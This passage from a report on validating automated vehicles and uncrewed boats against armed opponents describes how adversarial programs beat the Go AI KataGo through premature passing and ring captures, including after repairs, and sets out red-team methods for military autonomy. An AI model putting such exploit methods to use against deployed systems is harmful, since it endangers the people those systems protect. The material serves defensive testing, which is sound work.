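The raiders don't have to follow traffic law or habit. The law of war forbids some useful tricks, such as posing as a civilian in order to attack, but a safety case can't assume that an enemy will obey it. Physical limits still apply, so developers who use IEEE 2846 or RSS can set limits for an opponent based on what a vehicle is able to do, rather than on how people drive, as they normally would. With the RSS formula and the values used earlier, a lorry at 15 m/s needs a gap of about 40 m behind a vehicle that could stop instantly, for instance by hitting a mine. A military convoy can keep such a gap more easily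 than a car in city traffic.

Recording encounters in bulk is much harder with an armed opponent, because few hostile encounters occur before a war and the opponent has good reason to hide its best methods. Armed forces already keep some radar operating modes unused in peacetime so that rivals can't study them. Once fighting starts, records accumulate quickly, but they describe tactics that the opponent may already have dropped. Recordings of civilians on the same road remain useful.

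Faults are also harder to report and repair, because a burnt-out lorry may leave no log. Its owner may not know whether the software made a mistake or the raiders had enough explosives to succeed anyway. Road companies took days or months to fix the wrong predictions described earlier, but most of those faults needed unusual conditions to recur, whereas raiders who have found a fault can use it again the same afternoon. Quick repair still prevents many losses, so this assumption still partly holds.

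### Chance and search

Suppose the ADS loses track of a car that emerges from thick dust at a certain angle, and always crashes when this happens. This happens in 1 of every million ordinary encounters. In 10,000 ordinary encounters, the expected number of crashes is 10,000 × 0.000001, or 0.01, so there is about a 99% chance of seeing none.

If an opponent can create the same condition in one encounter in five, the expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.2, or 2,000, which is 200,000 times as many from the same weakness in the same software. A developer could confirm the one-in-a-million figure with about three million failure-free encounters in ordinary traffic, but the result would give no protection against the raiders.

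The opponent has to find the weakness first, which gives the developer some time. Suppose the 10,000 encounters happen at a steady 200 a week for 50 weeks, and the raiders discover the dust trick after 25 weeks. From then on, they cause 40 failures a week.

| Time from discovery to repair | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| No repair | 1,000 |
| 5 weeks | 200 |
| 1 week | 40 |

In ordinary traffic, repairing weaknesses one at a time steadily reduces failures. If the ADS had ten weaknesses like this one, fixing nine would cut the expected failures in 10,000 encounters from 0.1 to 0.01. But raiders who knew the tenth could still cause 2,000 failures. The nine repairs help against raiders only if they make the remaining weakness take longer to find, or if that weakness is harder to exploit than the others.

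Raiders can raise dust, park a car across the road or brake suddenly, but they can't produce low sun on a wet surface, although they can wait for it. It makes sense to sort known failures by whether, and how easily, another party could create the conditions that cause them. A failure that is extremely rare in traffic should get top priority if raiders need only a car and a dusty verge to cause it.

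### What happened to the strongest Go programs

The calculation assumes that an opponent can find a weakness that has not shown up in ordinary use. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and it looks ahead through possible moves before choosing one.

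Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It began with random play and trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's weights and had to make legal moves.

The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

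The researchers repeated the training against the repaired version of KataGo, and the attacker found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker still played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), tested this defence and two others. One alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type was to blame, but the ring attack beat the vision transformer too.

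The table shows how often the attackers won. A look-ahead step is one pass through the program's tree of possible moves, and about 64 steps per move are enough for superhuman play.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Look-ahead steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Ring attacker | None | 100% |
| Original KataGo | Ring attacker | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | Ring attacker | 10 million | 72% |
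| May 2023 KataGo, trained on ring positions | Same ring attacker | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 KataGo, trained on ring positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 KataGo, trained on ring positions | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| May 2024 KataGo, with more such training | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Version after nine rounds of repair | New attacker | 512 | 81% |

The 72% and the 0% each come from 50 games, and the 17.5% from 40. These samples are small, but in both studies a repair stopped the attack it was designed for, and further training usually produced a variant that worked. In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues trained the new attacker with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program.

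More look-ahead and more defensive training made attacks on the Go program KataGo harder. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more of this training could eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computation. However, with ten million steps of look-ahead, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, while an automated lorry has perhaps a second to react.

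KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave little warning, typically staying above 99% for most of the game and often until one move before it lost the ring. A high confidence score from an ADS may be equally uninformative when somebody has chosen the situation to deceive it. Ordinary use hadn't exposed the weakness either. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before.

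### From a board game to a vehicle

These experiments show that a system can have excellent average performance and still have a weakness that a much weaker player can exploit repeatedly. They don't show how often physical systems have such weaknesses, or how easily an enemy would find them. A Go attacker can lose any number of practice games without harm and choose exactly where to place each stone, while raiders lose people and vehicles when an attempt fails and can't control dust precisely.

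The attacker's access to the system also matters. Wang and colleagues tested the ring attacker, without retraining it, against two other strong programs. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Raiders who could not experiment with the lorry's software might do similarly badly. However, one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from records of the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. If someone finds a trick that people can understand, other raiders may need only a description of it.

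If an army buys a commercial ADS, its enemies may be able to buy the same product and practise against it in private. Capturing a lorry could give them similar access. The developer should therefore assume that an opponent has a working copy unless there is good evidence that it can't get one.

Tests need to change in two ways. First, after each repair, testers should let the attacker search again, both from its old method and from scratch. A tester who only replayed the original ring attack against the May 2023 version of KataGo would have seen KataGo lose none of 50 games, and could have wrongly concluded that the fault was gone.

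The pass mark also has to change. If a red team (people or programs that attack a system on the developer's behalf) makes 300 unsuccessful attacks, the developer can't conclude that the system's failure rate is below 1%, because the attacks aren't a random sample of what an enemy will try. It is more honest to report the team's effort, for example that it had a copy of the software, a month and a certain amount of computing power, and found no way to stop the lorry.

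Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much computing it takes to train a successful attacker. They also ask whether an attacker can make the program lose through blunders that a human would not make. That second test resembles the comparison with a reference driver in road tests, except that the attacker picks the scenarios.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense has required tests against adaptive adversaries since it first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The version effective from January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers semi-autonomous weapons and those that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the supply lorry, even though the lorry has an armed opponent. It would apply if the lorry carried a gun that the ADS or a remote operator could fire.

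The central requirement is that systems work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Department of Defense's 2012 version referred only to adaptive adversaries. The added words limit what a system must withstand, much as "reasonably foreseeable" does in IEEE 2846, because no system can withstand everything an enemy might conceivably do. The directive gives no figure or test for what is practicable, so it leaves the same question open as IEEE 2846 does. The Go results suggest that testers should not limit "practicable" to countermeasures that somebody has already used.

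The 2023 version also requires testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" that systems meet the requirement, where the earlier version required them to "ensure" it. Paul Scharre, in notes for the think tank CNAS (2023), called this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee success against an opponent who is still looking for weaknesses.

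Several other provisions fit this kind of opponent better than the road rules do:

- The definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and other enemy countermeasures, which are the kind of deliberate act that ISO 21448 leaves out.
- Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if the expected countermeasures become substantially different. For a road vehicle, this would be like reopening its approval because drivers had started to cut in differently.
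- Before fielding, tests must have demonstrated that people can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in good time. Later changes need further tests to confirm that they haven't degraded critical safety features.
- If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it must end the engagement or ask an operator.

The last provision gives a weapon a fallback roughly equivalent to a vehicle stopping, but ceasing fire may leave the people the weapon protects exposed. The directive allows for this by defining minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, so it does not require avoiding all risk by never engaging.

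The senior review does not apply to certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive it in cases of urgent military need. The testing rules have no such exception for defensive weapons. This matters because an attacker can choose when to strike and can flood these weapons with decoys.

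The directive leaves numerical standards to officials. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, while the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether systems under that office's oversight have passed realistic tests that include possible adversary action. As in a road safety case, much depends on the reviewers' judgement and independence.

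The 2023 directive may no longer be current. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 giving the Pentagon 90 days to update it and requiring annual reviews afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). That put the deadline in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported. In July, Tan was still arguing for an update to the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Anyone using the directive should check which version is in force.

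*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes provisions in Congress's 2027 defence bill that emphasise human judgement but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". He warned that adversaries might trigger such incidents so that host countries would withdraw US access to bases or airspace. Ordinary tests of military effectiveness could miss this danger, because an opponent with that aim can succeed without defeating the weapon or even surviving the encounter. The red team should therefore win a test if it makes the system harm a bystander, even when the system also completes its mission.

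### What limits an armed opponent

Opponents have limits too, and no system would pass a validation that assumed an all-powerful one. The firmest limits are physical. A car can't cross 100 m in a second or stop without some force acting on it, so the lorry can always rule out some actions if its sensors work.

Some tricks cost too much to be worth using against every lorry. If an attempt costs the raiders $20,000 and works one time in five, each success costs them $100,000. They are unlikely to spend that to destroy a cheap lorry carrying blankets, but they might to destroy ammunition before a major attack. A trick that uses a traffic cone costs almost nothing, so developers should deal with cheap tricks first. Using a trick also reveals it, so the raiders may save a good one for an important day, and a month without attacks is weak evidence that the lorry is safe.

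Military doctrine, the shared methods that forces teach and practise, makes behaviour more regular than one might expect from an adaptive opponent. A large force can't retrain all its drivers every week, so records of its recent behaviour may predict what it does fairly well for a time, but a developer needs to watch for when they stop doing so.

The case for borrowing road methods is strongest in peacetime. Rival warships and patrol boats meet often, usually without firing, and their crews normally want to return safely. The international collision regulations of 1972 apply to warships as well as merchant ships. When two powered vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way. The other vessel should hold its course and speed at first, but must act if the vessel giving way can no longer prevent a collision alone. Engineers can turn these duties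 into scenarios for an uncrewed boat, much as they do with road rules for a car at a junction.

Some rivals have added their own rules. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's passing ships, and agreed to meet yearly to discuss incidents. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which navies around the Pacific adopted in 2014, sets out common signals and precautions but is not legally binding. These arrangements make behaviour more predictable and give each side a way to report problems.

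Agreements on conduct at sea don't eliminate deliberate obstruction. In February 1988 two Soviet warships intentionally bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea, despite the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea. Uncrewed boats may be more tempting targets, since nobody aboard would get hurt. Peacetime validation for such boats should therefore include tests like those for drivers who block a robotaxi, with bumping and close passes added.

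Peacetime encounters also let a rival experiment. It can approach an uncrewed boat slowly to see how far away the boat starts to turn. A few more approaches at other speeds and angles may reveal most of the rule the boat follows. A navy could keep a different rule for wartime, but would then have much less experience of how that rule works among other vessels. It would have to test the wartime rule mainly in private exercises, against crews who are free to invent their own tactics.

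### Which methods transfer

Civilians will still use the supply road, and merchant ships will pass the patrol boat, so both systems need ordinary validation for these encounters as well as tests against the opponent. The verdicts below concern only encounters with the opponent.

| Method | Verdict | Reason, or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Track tests of braking, steering and sensors | Transfers | Physical performance doesn't depend on the other party's motives, though the tests must include damage and jamming |
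| Tracing a failure through perception, forecast and plan | Transfers | The vehicle must send out its records before an enemy can destroy it |
| Stated limits on others' behaviour, including RSS | Transfers with changes | Use physical limits instead of those based on law or habit |
| Scenario sets | Transfers with changes | Choose conditions by whether an opponent can create them, not by how common they are |
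| Closed-loop simulation | Transfers with changes | Add opponents that search for failures, and let them search again after every repair |
| Reference driver | Transfers with changes | Let the attacker choose the scenarios, and look for blunders that a trained human would avoid |
| Safety case | Transfers with changes | State the opponent's assumed access, skill, time and budget |
| Monitoring after release | Transfers with changes | Treat one unexplained failure as a possible start of many, and set a deadline for repair |
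| V2X | Transfers with changes | Expect jamming and false messages, and require the system to work without a radio |
| Calibration of forecasts on recorded traffic | Does not transfer | The opponent can make an event common because the forecast gives it a low probability |
| Failure rates from miles driven or random encounters | Does not transfer | The opponent chooses how often the dangerous condition occurs |
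| Stopping as the general fallback | Does not transfer | A stationary vehicle may be what the opponent wants |
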